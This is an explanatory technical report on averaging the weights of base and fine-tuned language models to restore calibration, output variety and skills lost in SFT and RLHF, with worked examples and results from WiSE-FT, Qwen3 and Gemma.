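# Averaging the weights of base and fine-tuned language models to recover what alignment training removes

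## What alignment training changes in a language model

Weight interpolation combines two versions of a neural network by averaging their weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes. Researchers use it to partly undo alignment training, which turns a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant. Alignment training makes a model far more usable, but also tends to make it overconfident and repetitive, and sometimes worse at tasks it could do before. Averaging the weights from before and after can restore some of what was lost without training the model further.

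### From text predictor to assistant

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, adjusting its weights to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. This produces a base model.

A base model continues text, which isn't the same as following instructions. When OpenAI researchers asked the base model GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments, none about a frog. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give this example in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* and describe the training method that became the standard remedy. They called the resulting models InstructGPT.

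The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT). About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 further on roughly 13,000 prompts, using the same next-token objective as before but on good answers instead of web pages. They then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences as a score. Finally, they adjusted the language model's weights so that its answers scored highly, with a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model.

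Written out, RLHF looks for the model π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, and π_ref is the SFT model. KL measures how far the probabilities of π have moved from those of π_ref, and β sets the price of moving. The problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

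π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponential turns differences in reward into ratios between probabilities. If the SFT model gives two answers equally often and the reward model scores one of them a single point higher, the favoured answer gets 73% of their combined probability when β = 1 and more than 99.99% when β = 0.1. A mild preference among labellers can therefore become near-certainty in the model. One purpose of the penalty is to prevent this kind of collapse, so the choice of β matters a good deal.

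Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues propose, aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It trains directly on pairs of answers, one that a person preferred and one that they rejected. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the strongest updates for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

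Post-training is all the training that follows the text-prediction stage, and it produces a tuned model. In the standard recipe, each stage adjusts the weights from the previous one. The tuned model therefore has the same architecture as its base, and every weight in one has a counterpart in the other.

### What a base model's probabilities are good for

The text-prediction stage minimizes cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the training text, where p is the probability the model gave to what actually came next. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, therefore treat a base model as an estimate of a distribution and compare it to a weather forecaster. When a good forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it should rain about 70% of the time. Statisticians call this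 calibration.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why calibration should emerge for whole answers as well as for single tokens. Suppose that on some group of questions a model puts 70% of its probability on its top answer but is right only 60% of the time. If each answer counts only as right or wrong, the model's average loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or about 0.696. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. Training that minimizes this loss should find such an easy improvement, provided the network can represent, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. The prediction held up well in more than 650 evaluations. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, while base models that reasoned step by step through mathematics problems were not.

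Probabilities like these can serve as forecasts. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, models and 171 neuroscience experts tried to pick the real abstract from two versions. The models averaged 81.4% and the experts 63.4%, and base versions beat their chat-tuned counterparts by a few percentage points. A base model can also stand in for a varied population, since repeated samples from it should vary roughly as people's statements do. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) found that, on questions from a Pew survey of American adults, answers sampled from base models matched the real spread of opinion more closely than those from tuned models, although tuned models were generally better at stating the percentages when asked directly. A calibrated model also lets a reader tell a 55% answer from a 95% one and check only the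 first.

A model that matches its training text can still be wrong. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A developer wants a model to represent how common the belief is, but not to assert it in half of its answers. Kalai and colleagues show that calibration itself leads to errors. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Post-training repairs some of these faults, and people who average the two kinds of model want to keep at least some of these improvements. When a task required sticking to a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

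### What tuning can erode

The losses are in skills and knowledge, calibration, and variety of output. The loss of skills was noticed first. Ouyang and colleagues found that after RLHF their models did worse than GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP (questions about a passage of text), on HellaSwag (choosing the sensible continuation of a description) and on translation from French to English. They called this an "alignment tax", a loss of performance that comes with making a model behave as its users intend. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) had already used the term, reporting that the tax was small for large models steered towards helpful behaviour by a prompt alone, with no change to their weights. Ouyang and colleagues worried that a high tax would give people a reason to use the unaligned model.

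Mixing some ordinary text prediction into the RLHF updates reduced all the performance losses and raised HellaSwag above GPT-3's level, but DROP, SQuAD and translation still lagged. Raising β, the penalty for drifting from the starting model, worked less well because it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the lost scores. Both remedies act during training, so anyone who wants a different balance has to train again.

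In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2026) have since broadened the term "alignment tax", arguing that it should include lost calibration and lost variety as much as lost accuracy. The rest of this report uses the broader sense.

Calibration needs a measure. The usual one is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts a model's answers into groups by confidence, typically ten groups of equal width (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right:

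ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

where n_m is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. Say a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and gets five of them right. Its accuracy in that group is 0.5, its confidence is 0.9, and the gap is 0.4. If those are all its answers, its ECE is 0.4. If it also gives ten answers at 60% and gets six right, that second gap is zero and the ECE over all twenty answers is 0.2.

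ECE has to be read alongside accuracy, because a model can have a low ECE without being useful. A model that gave every option in a four-way quiz a probability of 25%, and was right a quarter of the time, would have an ECE of zero. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) found something close to this in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the Pythia family of small base models scored barely above chance at every size, while their ECE fell steadily as the models grew.

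In the same study, Zhu and colleagues examined which part of post-training harms calibration, and attributed most of the harm to SFT. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, on collections of instructions and answers (many papers call this instruction tuning). They then measured ECE on next-token prediction, factual completions from Wikipedia and exam questions. Calibration generally got worse, and longer training worsened it more. Training on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples generated by another language model, also harmed calibration more than training on examples written by volunteers. Adding RLHF after SFT did not make calibration significantly worse.

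That last finding is weaker than it looks, because the RLHF run started from a model whose calibration SFT had already harmed. The run also used LoRA, a technique that freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones, and LoRA had limited the damage when the team used it for SFT too. Later evidence points the other way. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three relatives of Mistral-7B and found that the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were both better calibrated. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. There is some theoretical reason to expect this, since preference training drops the cross-entropy loss that SFT keeps. But the LLaMA results suggest that training on a small and repetitive set of examples can harm calibration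 under cross-entropy as well. The stage that does the damage probably varies with the training recipe, but the damage itself is common. Hu and colleagues found a higher ECE after tuning in all seven pairs of models they compared on one demanding benchmark.

Variety is the range of outputs a model produces when given the same request many times. It matters for brainstorming and fiction, for simulating a population, and for any method that samples many attempts at a problem and keeps the best. Tuned models can lose much of this variety. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked the tuned model GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100 and got 42 in 78% of calls.

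### Averaging the weights

Interpolation works on the finished models. For every weight in the network, it computes

θ(λ) = (1 − λ) · θ_earlier + λ · θ_later

where θ_earlier is the weight's value before some stage of tuning and θ_later its value afterwards. The mixing coefficient λ is the share given to the later, more tuned model, so that λ = 0 is the earlier model and λ = 1 the later one. A weight that stood at 0.20 before tuning and 0.30 after it becomes 0.25 at λ = 0.5, and 0.28 at λ = 0.8. The earlier model is often the base, but it can equally be the SFT model if RLHF is the stage that someone wants to soften. Some papers attach the coefficient to the earlier model instead. Their values appear here converted to this convention.

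The technique is a form of model merging. In *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) define model merging as combining the parameters of several networks into one without additional training. The merged model takes no more compute to run than either original model, while an ensemble, which runs both models and pools their predictions, takes about twice as much.

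Interpolation requires both sets of weights. A company can average any two checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from its own training runs. Outsiders can do this only with open-weight models, such as those in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and only where the developer has released the earlier version along with the tuned one. They can't do it with a model available only through an online interface, and Grief-Albert and colleagues note that developers do not release the base versions of frontier models.

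Each value of λ gives a model with its own scores, and a Pareto front helps in comparing these models. Suppose model A follows 80% of instructions with an ECE of 0.40, model B follows 78% with an ECE of 0.15, and model C follows 70% with an ECE of 0.20. B beats C on both measures, so B is the better choice if only these two matter. The choice between A and B depends on what the model is for. A and B make up the Pareto front, the set of models for which switching to another improves one measure only by worsening the other. Interpolation does not have to trade one parent's strengths for the other's at a fixed rate, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. A model halfway between two others may do better than the average of their scores, or may not work at all.

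## Why averaging two models' weights can work

A network with only two hidden units is enough to show how averaging can fail. For a positive input x, it computes

f(x) = v₁ · relu(w₁ · x) + v₂ · relu(w₂ · x)

where relu leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose that model A does all its work in the first unit, with w₁ = v₁ = 2 and zeros elsewhere. Its output is 2 · 2x = 4x. Model B does the same work in the second unit, with w₂ = v₂ = 2 and zeros elsewhere, so its output is also 4x. The two models agree on every positive input. But averaging them sets all four weights to 1, and the averaged model outputs x + x = 2x, half of what both parents give.

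The order of the units within a layer is arbitrary, so a layer of n units has n! equivalent arrangements. There is no reason to expect two networks that learn the same task from different random starts to end up with the same one. Some researchers have tried rearranging one network's units to match the other's before averaging. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, describe the results up to then as moderate.

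Averaging works much better when two models are close together and use the same units for the same jobs. Take two networks with a single unit each. One has w = v = 2 and outputs 4x, and the other has w = v = 2.2 and outputs 4.84x. The average of their outputs is 4.42x. Averaging their weights gives w = v = 2.1 and an output of 4.41x, which is almost the same. For a unit like this, with positive weights, the gap between averaging the outputs and averaging the weights has an exact formula:

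gap = λ(1 − λ) · (w_B − w_A) · (v_B − v_A) · x

With λ = 0.5 and both weights 0.2 apart, the gap is 0.25 · 0.2 · 0.2 · x = 0.01x. Doubling the distance between the models would quadruple the gap. The formula also explains why the two-unit network fails. Both weights of each unit differ by 2, so each unit loses 0.25 · 2 · 2 · x = x, and the whole network loses 2x.

### Linear mode connectivity and a shared starting point

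Real networks have too many weights for this sort of arithmetic, so researchers instead build mixtures at evenly spaced values of λ along the line between two models and measure the error of each. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) defines the barrier between two models as the highest error on the line minus the two models' mean error. If the two models get 8% and 10% of answers wrong and the worst mixture gets 30% wrong, the barrier is 21 percentage points.

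Two models have linear mode connectivity when the barrier between them is about zero (Frankle and colleagues allowed up to 2 points). A "mode" is a good solution found by training, and "linear" means that the path between the two solutions is straight. Earlier work had found curved low-error paths between networks with different random starts, but those paths don't help with averaging because an average always lies on the straight line.

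Frankle and colleagues made two copies of each of several untrained image classifiers and trained both copies on the same images, but in different random orders and with different random alterations. For every network except the smallest, error rose to the level of random guessing partway along the straight line between the two copies' weights. This rise, called a barrier, disappeared when the team trained the network for long enough before copying it. The small network ResNet-20 needed 3% of its training before the split, and the larger ResNet-50 needed 20%. A later split also leaves the copies less time to drift apart, so the team repeated the test on two kinds of network with full-length training after the split. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the first test.

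Fine-tuning resembles splitting a training run very late. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) took a network trained to classify ordinary photographs and fine-tuned it twice on each of several new tasks, including chest X-rays and quick drawings. There was generally no barrier between the two resulting models, and some weighted averages of the two did slightly better than either model. Pairs of models trained on the same tasks from random weights had clear barriers between them.

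Distance explains part of the difference. On the drawings, the straight-line distance between the two sets of weights was 219 for the fine-tuned pair and 777 for the random-start pair. But on the X-rays, the distances were 200 and 255, and the random-start pair still had a barrier. The X-ray pairs differed more in the features their layers computed. In one early layer, the similarity between the two networks' features, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.82 for the fine-tuned pair and 0.009 for the random-start pair. A shared starting point therefore seems to affect what the parts of the network compute as well as how far the weights move.

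These experiments compared two models trained from the same starting model. Softening alignment means mixing a tuned model with the base model it started from, which may be poor at the task that the tuning taught. If the base model follows 20% of instructions and the tuned version follows 80%, there is no reason to expect every mixture to reach 80%. Researchers instead compare the mixture with a straight line between the two scores, which gives 50% at λ = 0.5. This is a low bar, because a developer could reach it without averaging weights, by flipping a coin to choose which model answers each request.

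### Averaging weights as a shortcut to averaging outputs

The one-unit example generalizes. In an appendix, Rame and colleagues give a short proof that averaging nearby weights approximates averaging outputs, using a Taylor expansion, which replaces a smooth function near a point by a straight-line approximation. Let d be the list of differences θ_later − θ_earlier. The earlier model then lies a step of −λd away from the mixture, and the later model a step of (1 − λ)d. For small steps, the outputs are

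f(x, θ_earlier) ≈ f(x, θ(λ)) − λ · (∇f · d)

f(x, θ_later) ≈ f(x, θ(λ)) + (1 − λ) · (∇f · d)

where ∇f is the gradient, the rate at which the mixture's output changes with each weight. Now average the two outputs, with share 1 − λ for the earlier model and λ for the later one. The gradient terms become −λ(1 − λ) and +λ(1 − λ) times the same quantity, so they cancel:

(1 − λ) · f(x, θ_earlier) + λ · f(x, θ_later) = f(x, θ(λ)) + O(‖d‖²)

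The last term is an error that shrinks with the square of the distance between the models, as the gap did in the one-unit network. If the error is small, the averaged weights give nearly the same outputs as an ensemble of the two models.

For a language model, the outputs in question are the scores that it gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. Averaging these scores amounts to raising each model's probabilities to the power of its share, multiplying them together and rescaling. Suppose the earlier model is the SFT model and the later one has reached the exact RLHF optimum described in the previous section. For an answer one token long, the combined probability is then proportional to

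π_ref(y|x) · exp(λ · r(x, y)/β)

This is the model that RLHF would have produced with a penalty of β/λ instead of β. Mixing at λ = 0.5 after training would therefore act like having trained with twice the penalty for drift. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, mixing would lower the favoured answer's share from more than 99.99% to 99.3% at λ = 0.5, and to 73% at λ = 0.1. Real training doesn't reach the exact optimum and real answers run to many tokens, so the example is a guide to the direction of the effect rather than its size.

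The Taylor argument doesn't say how close is close enough. The error depends on how strongly the network's output curves between the two models as well as on the distance between them. Nor does it say that the ensemble will be any good. An ensemble beats its members when they make different mistakes, and Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, worked out what this implies for weight averages. If M models come from the same kind of training run, the expected squared error of their average is

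bias² + (1/M) · variance + ((M − 1)/M) · covariance + O(Δ²)

Bias is the error that remains in the models' average prediction, and variance is the scatter that comes from accidents of training. Covariance measures how far the models go wrong together, and Δ is the distance of the weights from their average. Two models with unrelated errors have a covariance of zero, so averaging them halves the variance. If they always make the same errors, covariance equals variance and averaging gains nothing. The models should therefore differ in their predictions but not much in their weights, and these two aims pull against each other. A base model and its tuned version don't come from the same kind of run, so the formula doesn't strictly apply to them, though the tension does. (A later theorem, covered with the skills lost in RLHF, makes a related point about the features that the two models use.)

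### WiSE-FT: mixing a tuned model with its own starting point

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, tested averaging a parent model with its fine-tuned child on image classifiers. Most of their experiments used CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures and captions from the web. CLIP can sort pictures into categories without any training on that task, by checking which of several captions, such as "a photo of a lemon", fits best. Researchers call this zero-shot classification. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, improves its accuracy there but often lowers it on other kinds of picture, a loss that resembles an alignment tax. Their remedy, WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning), is to fine-tune as usual and then average the tuned weights with the original ones.

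They measured accuracy on ImageNet and on five test sets whose images differ from ImageNet's. ImageNetV2 is a new attempt to reproduce the original test set. ImageNet-R contains renditions such as paintings and sculptures, and ImageNet Sketch contains drawings. ObjectNet shows objects in varied scenes, and ImageNet-A collects photographs that an older classifier got wrong. The results for one of the CLIP models, ViT-L/14@336px, were as follows:

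| Accuracy (%) | Before tuning (λ = 0) | Average (λ = 0.5) | After tuning (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 86.8 | 86.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5 | 79.5 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 89.4 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9 | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 71.1 | 63.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 79.9 | 65.4 |
| Mean of the five shifted sets | 73.4 | 76.9 | 68.6 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 9.6 points on ImageNet but lowered it by 4.8 points on the shifted sets. Averaging the two models' weights equally kept the whole gain, more than reversed the loss, and beat both models on all six test sets. Choosing the best λ for each measure separately would have added little, raising ImageNet accuracy to 87.1% and average accuracy on the shifted sets to 77.4%.

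To understand the result, Wortsman and colleagues studied a simpler case, in which fine-tuning changes only the last layer. The rest of the network turns a picture x into a list of features g(x), and the last layer multiplies these by a table of weights W to score each category. Both models have the same g(x), so

g(x)ᵀ · [(1 − λ)W₀ + λW₁] = (1 − λ) · g(x)ᵀW₀ + λ · g(x)ᵀW₁

Here, averaging the weights is exactly the same as averaging the outputs, with no Taylor approximation. In the one-unit network, this corresponds to changing v and leaving w alone, which makes the gap formula zero. The mixture at λ = 0.5 scored 75.9% on the shifted sets, compared with 73.4% before tuning and 72.6% after it. On ImageNet it scored 83.7%, below the tuned model's 85.2%. Combining two sets of predictions can therefore be enough to improve results under shift. Mixing the fully tuned model did better on both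 measures.

The reason is that each model is more confident than the other on different pictures. The team measured confidence by the margin between a model's highest and second-highest scores, which was larger for the tuned model on ImageNet and for the original model on the shifted sets. In an average of scores, a large margin outweighs a small one. Suppose the original model scores a sketch 5 for "lemon" and 1 for "orange", while the tuned model gives 2 and 3. The averages are 3.5 and 2, so the mixture answers "lemon". When the two models disagreed, the mixture's answer matched the original model's more often than the tuned model's on every shifted set except ImageNetV2, which closely resembles ImageNet. On ImageNet itself, it matched the tuned model's more often.

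This mechanism depends on the more confident model also being the more accurate one, which is a reason for caution with language models. An overconfident tuned model may outweigh its base even on questions the base would answer more accurately. A lower λ would reduce the tuned model's influence.

For models with every layer tuned, Wortsman and colleagues found that the mixture's accuracy at every λ was on or above the straight line between its parents' accuracies, both on ImageNet and on all five shifted sets. At λ = 0.5, that line passes through 81.4% on ImageNet and 71.0% on the shifted average, and the mixture was more than 5 points higher on both. On all six sets, some value of λ also gave a mixture at least as accurate as the better parent, which choosing randomly between the two models could not achieve.

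Similar gains appeared with other image models and other data, even when the original model was weak. CLIP scored below 30% on shifted sets of satellite and wildlife images before tuning, yet mixing it in at λ = 0.5 raised the tuned model's accuracy on them by 3.5 and 6.2 points. Attempts to get the same balance during training, by changing the learning rate, the length of training or a penalty for moving away from the original weights, did not match the best curve of mixtures. The only other method that matched it was a running average of the weights over the course of training.

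Their experiments covered only image classification, although others have since applied WiSE-FT to language models trained to reason. Even with CLIP, the method doesn't always help. Abdollahpoorrostam (2024), in *In Search of the Successful Interpolation*, mixed each of nine fine-tuned versions of CLIP with the original and tested the mixtures on ImageNet-A. Some pairs improved considerably, but for others no mixture beat the original. All nine versions started from the same model, so a shared starting point doesn't guarantee an improvement.

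### Do tuned models sit in sharp minima?

Hu and colleagues offer a geometric explanation of why mixing a language model with its base restores calibration. It treats the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, as the height of a landscape in which each location is a set of weights. A minimum, or low point, is sharp if the loss rises steeply around it and flat if the loss rises slowly. If the loss rises as 50s² with distance s from one minimum and as 0.5s² from another, a step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 at the first and 0.005 at the second. Sharpness usually means the curvature in the steepest direction, as it does in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026).

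On this account, instruction tuning drives a model into a sharp minimum, where it puts nearly all its probability on a few outputs. The base model lies in a broader basin and spreads its probability more widely. Error stays low along the line between the two, so averaging moves the weights out of the sharp minimum towards a flatter region, where models should be better calibrated and perform better on new data.

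Hu and colleagues didn't measure the sharpness of their models. Measuring it directly takes a great deal of computation for large networks, but there are substitutes that take less. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) introduces one that requires fewer than ten passes through the network once the update direction is known, and applies it to models with up to 7 billion weights. A variant measures the curvature of one loss while training reduces another. It would suit this case well, because a base model and its tuned version minimize different losses and so, strictly speaking, don't lie in the same loss landscape.

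Some evidence fits the explanation. Stochastic weight averaging, an earlier method, averages checkpoints from a single training run. Its inventors found that it led to wider minima and better generalization, according to *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024). Neyshabur and colleagues similarly suggested that mixing the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same base, when both lie in one basin, may give a point nearer the basin's centre.

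The closest evidence from language models comes from Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. They added random noise to the weights of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models and tested general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. Scores barely changed until the noise reached a certain size, and then they collapsed. This stable region, or basin, was broad for general knowledge and narrower for some of the skills that developers add later, such as coding in Llama and Qwen and safety in Mistral. In Llama and Qwen, however, the basin for safety was as wide as the one for general knowledge. Larger models also had wider basins.

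Chen and colleagues' findings support only part of this account. They compared different skills within a model, rather than a base model with its tuned version. The landscape had a flat floor when they scored each answer as right or wrong, but it was smooth, with no flat floor, when they used the probabilities the models assigned. Calibration depends on those probabilities. However, they note that a model's confidence may change inside a basin while its answers stay correct. If that holds along the line from a tuned model to its base, mixing could restore calibration with little loss of accuracy, whether or not the tuned model is in a sharp minimum.

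The basins aren't flat in every direction either. Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction and found that a short step along it destroyed the skills they tested. Averaging depends on the line between the two models, which Hu and colleagues extended past the tuned model by setting λ above 1. As λ rose from 1.1 to 2, accuracy on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, fell from 75.4% to 10.3%, and accuracy on hard mathematics problems fell from 55.1% to 0.6%. Performance evidently becomes poor not far beyond the tuned model, but this doesn't show that the region around the base model is flatter.

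Research on image models gives more direct reasons to doubt the flat-minimum account. In Abdollahpoorrostam's nine versions of CLIP, overall sharpness didn't predict which mixtures would succeed, and the flatter models did consistently worse on ImageNet-A. The mixtures that failed came from tuned models in which at least one layer had almost no sharpness, the opposite of what the account would suggest. Nine models are a small sample, but *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) reports a similar pattern from a broader set of experiments, including fine-tuned versions of CLIP and the language model BERT. Sharpness didn't correlate well with generalization, and in several cases sharper models did better on shifted data.

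Ramé and colleagues had raised a different objection in 2022. If averaging helped because it finds flat minima, sharpness-aware minimization, which optimizes for flatness directly, should do at least as well. But weight averaging beat it on data that differed from the training set, and combining the two methods helped only on data similar to the training set. They therefore turned to an explanation based on the models' different errors.

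The dispute isn't settled, partly because researchers measure sharpness in different ways. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a new measure that did track generalization, including in fine-tuned CLIP models. Researchers also disagree about which of the two models is in the sharper minimum. *Lost in the Non-convex Loss Landscape* (2026), which studies time-series models, assumes that large-scale pre-training leaves a model in a sharp minimum and that interpolation smooths it out.

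Hu and colleagues also interpret weight averaging in Bayesian terms. A Bayesian would average the predictions of all plausible sets of weights, giving each set a share equal to its probability given the data. This average is less certain where plausible models disagree, so there is good reason to expect it to be better calibrated. By the Taylor argument, a single network with averaged weights can approximate an average of predictions. But a mixture of a base model and its tuned version contains only two models, and someone chooses λ rather than calculating it as a probability from data. The Bayesian reading is therefore an analogy, and it doesn't predict the best λ or explain why a mixture should be more accurate than both original models.

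Hu and colleagues say they have no formal theory of why such mixtures work, but suggest that landscape geometry and Bayesian averaging could help develop one. The best-supported explanation so far comes from WiSE-FT: averaging the weights of nearby models works like ensembling them, so errors in one can be offset by the other. The two methods are exactly equivalent only when tuning changes only the last layer. When every layer of a language model is tuned, developers still have to build the mixtures and test them.

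## Choosing the two checkpoints and combining them

Making a mixture takes three steps: choosing an earlier checkpoint, checking that it is compatible with the tuned model, and combining the two sets of weights. Choosing the checkpoint needs more thought than combining the weights, which takes a few lines of code.

### Step 1: Choose the earlier checkpoint

The later checkpoint is the tuned model whose lost properties someone wants to recover. The earlier one should come from before the training stage that removed them, but no further back than necessary, because the combined model takes on the earlier model's weaknesses as well as its strengths.

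The base model is the natural choice for recovering calibration or variety. It predates all post-training, so it still has whatever later stages removed, but it lacks everything they added. If RLHF did the damage, the SFT model is a safer choice. It already follows instructions, so mixing it in puts less of that ability at risk, though it can't restore anything that SFT removed. If SFT itself did harm, a checkpoint from early in SFT is a compromise. Zhu and colleagues found that longer SFT worsened calibration more, so an early checkpoint should have learned the form of an answer while losing less. Outsiders can rarely try this, because it requires a checkpoint from the middle of someone else's training run.

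Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning* how much the choice of earlier checkpoint can matter. They used four 4-billion-parameter models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family: a base model, an Instruct model that answers directly, a Thinking model that reasons at length first, and a hybrid that can do either. They used the Thinking model as the later checkpoint, set λ to 0.8 and tried each of the others as the earlier one. The tests were AIME'25 (competition mathematics), IFEval (following explicit instructions) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science). The table also gives σ, their measure of how much each model's weights differ from the Thinking model's.

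| Earlier checkpoint | σ from Thinking model | AIME'25 (%) | IFEval (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 0.0269 | 80.5 | 87.0 | 66.2 |
| Hybrid | 0.0633 | 81.9 | 88.0 | 66.2 |
| Base | 0.0638 | 67.7 | 85.0 | 62.3 |

The Thinking model scored 80.4% on AIME'25 by itself. Mixing in a one-fifth share of the base model lowered that score by almost 13 points, while the same share of either of the other models did not lower it. The mixture with the base model could still solve the problems, but less reliably. In 64 attempts at each problem, all three mixtures solved 93.3% of the problems at least once.

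It would be easy to blame distance. Song and Zheng give a standard bound for an equal average of two models:

loss of the average − mean loss of the two models ≤ (L/8) · ‖θ_later − θ_earlier‖²

where L is the largest curvature of the loss. Models that are further apart can therefore lose more. The Instruct and Thinking models are less than half as far from each other as either is from the base (σ is 0.0562 between the base and Instruct), which makes them an easier pair to average. But the hybrid is almost exactly as far from the Thinking model as the base is, and it gave the best mixture on AIME'25. What the earlier model can already do seems to have mattered more here than how far away it was. Wu and colleagues likewise suggest that reliable reasoning on hard problems depends on training in instruction following, which the base model lacks.

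A result from one pair of models is a poor guide to another, because post-training changes some models more than others and harms different aspects of their performance. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten options each, Hu and colleagues found that tuning raised the ECE of Gemma-3-12B from 0.024 to 0.533 and lowered its accuracy by 2.5 points. In Llama-3.1-8B, tuning raised the ECE only from 0.059 to 0.191 and improved accuracy by 5 points, so averaging with the base model can restore less calibration and could lose more accuracy.

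The same λ can also produce different behaviour in models of different sizes, so a value chosen on a small pair may not suit a larger one. In Wu and colleagues' mixtures of the 4-billion-parameter Instruct and Thinking models, the share of AIME'25 answers with explicit reasoning rose from 1% at λ = 0.4 to 100% at λ = 0.6. In the 30-billion-parameter versions, it was zero at λ = 0.5 and 48% at λ = 0.6.

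### Step 2: Check that the pair is compatible

The usual tool for merging language models is MergeKit, an open-source program from the company Arcee. Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024) state in *Arcee's MergeKit* that linear averaging requires models with the same architecture and initialization. Software can check the architecture by comparing the name and shape of every weight matrix. This comparison can't confirm a shared initialization, because two networks trained from different random starts may have identical shapes and still produce a useless average, as the two-unit example showed. The user has to confirm from the developer's documentation that one model came from the other.

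In *MeRoTune*, Faroz (2026) applied such a filter to fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct before running any benchmarks. One Russian model failed because its makers had replaced the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, which left a vocabulary of 145,152 tokens instead of 151,936. Another candidate came only as a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, without the full model. Adding an adapter's changes to the base weights would produce a full checkpoint. A third candidate was a different class of model.

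Vocabulary matters because a language model stores a row of numbers, called an embedding, for each token it can read, and usually a second row for each token it can write. If row 5,000 stands for "lemon" in one model and "tax" in the other, their average isn't useful. The tables may be the same size even when the tokens differ, so it helps to compare the token lists themselves. If the sizes differ, the software may resize the tables, which makes the problem easy to miss. According to an older guide to mergekit, the program cut the tables down to the smallest size in the merge when there was no tokenizer setting.

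#### Chat markers that the base model never learned

Two checkpoints can have the same vocabulary even if one was never trained on some of its tokens. Chat models use special tokens to mark the structure of a conversation. In Llama 3, one token ends a turn and two others enclose the speaker's name. The base model's vocabulary includes these tokens, but Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, reports in *Finetune Llama 3* (2024) that the base model was never trained on them. The company counted 287 untrained tokens in all, most of them reserved for future use. According to Hugging Face's *Llama 3 8B fixed special embedding*, the base model's embedding rows for the three chat tokens are zero.

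Averaging a row of zeros with a trained row e gives

(1 − λ) · 0 + λ · e = λe

so at λ = 0.5 every chat marker has half its proper strength. The effect is easiest to see in the table for writing tokens, where a token's score is the product of its row and the network's final internal state. Suppose the tuned model is ready to stop and scores the end-of-turn marker 20 and the next-best token 14. If nothing else changes, halving the row lowers the marker's score to 10, and the model carries on writing. An evaluator might then blame the mixture for rambling when the fault lies in a few rows of one table.

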